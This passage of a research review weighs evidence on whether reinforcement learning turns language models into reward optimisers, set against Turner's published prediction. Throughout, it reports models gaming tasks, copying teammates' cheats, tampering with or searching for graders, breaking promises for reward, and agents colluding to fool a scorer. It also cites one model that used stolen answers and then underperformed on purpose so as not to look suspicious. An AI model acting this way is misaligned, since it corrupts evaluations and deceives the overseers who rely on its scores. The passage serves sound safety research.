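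Reinforcement learning seems to make gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Across eight settings, the second model in each pair gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often than the first. In a customer service setting, for example, a model could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. The rate of gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Many of the training tasks involved coding, so much of what the models learned may have been specific to code. Some of the increase may also reflect greater skill, since the first models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit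 it.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Some cheating also spreads by example. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, though agents rarely cheated alone. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which should have put them off if they had cared only about getting their work accepted. The label had some effect, since more agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but imitation must explain a good part of the behaviour.

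### From gaming to tampering

The main earlier evidence on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Anthropic presented in 2024 as a controlled study of how gaming could, in principle, lead to worse behaviour. Turner counts 8 cases of tampering, about one in 4,000 trials. He emphasises that the model almost never altered the reward function, even though it was obviously broken.

That is reasonable evidence about the model Anthropic tested, but weaker evidence about later models, which are more capable and have had far more reinforcement learning. It also concerns only tampering, and Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable way to test for reward optimisation that doesn't involve tampering.

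Later work has found more serious behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat could also begin to deceive and sabotage, which they had not been trained to do. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic system card in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also report that, in some tests, the o3 checkpoints opened the grading script or searched for the grader in up to a third of samples. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked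 together on ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

Editing a scorer's output is tampering in the strict sense, and hiding how one got a score is an attempt to deceive the process that assigns it. Reading a grading script or using stolen answers isn't tampering. Both tampering and attempted deception have now occurred outside an artificial curriculum, although these cases don't establish how common such behaviour is or why the models did it.

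### Has Turner's prediction been resolved?

Turner considers evidence of gaming irrelevant to his claim, and he is also wary of relying on what models write about reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. His 2022 argument was only against the last possibility.

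In the belief experiments, a model broke 87% of its promises under one belief about the grader and 9% under the other, which a loose use of the word wouldn't explain. Repeating a stereotype from pretraining is a less likely explanation for the growth during reinforcement learning, because all four checkpoints started from the same pretrained model. Training could still have strengthened the stereotype, though. The experiments can't distinguish between the last two possibilities, since both kinds of model would follow the grader.

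The toy environment prompted a dispute about whether o3 had long-term plans or cared about reward in the current episode. One commenter argued that a model with long-term plans wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, because doing so reveals its misalignment and invites retraining, so a model that does follow it probably cares about reward in the current episode. The reply was that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had no reason to avoid looking misaligned. Honest offers of reward for bad behaviour would normally help to settle the question, but almost any mention of reward led the model to reason at length about what the testers really wanted.

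Turner's published prediction avoids motives and sets three conditions on behaviour. A single system has to meet all of them.

**It chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.** The 87% figure doesn't meet this criterion, because the model that broke its promise still completed its coding task. It gave up honesty for reward, but not the task. Choosing between comprehensions and loops doesn't sacrifice the task either. The number game is a better match, since the model gets the supposed reward only by disobeying the request, but it is one very small task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer models a similar choice in a quiz, telling them in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This was among the settings with the most gaming. But a quiz and a number game are not a diverse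 set of tasks, and a model might read a statement about the grader as a disguised instruction.

**The tendency comes from standard reinforcement learning.** Turner rules out models that someone has told to maximise reward or trained on demonstrations of it, because he thinks it would be easy to make a reward optimiser deliberately. The o3 checkpoints largely meet this condition, since they come from a production run and the documents added afterwards described what the grader liked without asking the model to comply. The three models trained to please a chosen authority clearly don't meet it. Whether Redwood's models do is debatable, because they learned from ordinary rewards but in environments where they could edit the tests.

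**It tries to influence the reward signal.** Turner's examples include altering the reward function or stored values and deceiving the process that assigns reward. The agents that METR investigated come closest to this, because they acted on the scorer as well as the task. But they were seeking a benchmark score, and nobody has shown that they would also choose reward over the task across a wide range of other work.

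No published result described here meets all the conditions of Turner's prediction, so by his terms it still stands in December 2026. The evidence against him has grown on the second condition and, to a lesser extent, the third. The first condition is still the main gap, partly because few experiments have offered models that choice. Researchers could fill it by combining the belief method with tasks in which the rewarded action leaves the work undone.

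The prediction is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which doesn't mention tampering. His second prediction adds a further requirement, evidence that the tendency didn't come from stories about misaligned AI. A laboratory could provide this by repeating the result in a model trained without text about AI, by showing that the tendency remains after such stereotypes are removed, or by tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. The o3 results are a first step towards tracing it, since sensitivity to the grader grew while the pretraining stayed the same. But reinforcement learning might have had nothing to strengthen in a model pretrained without text about graders.
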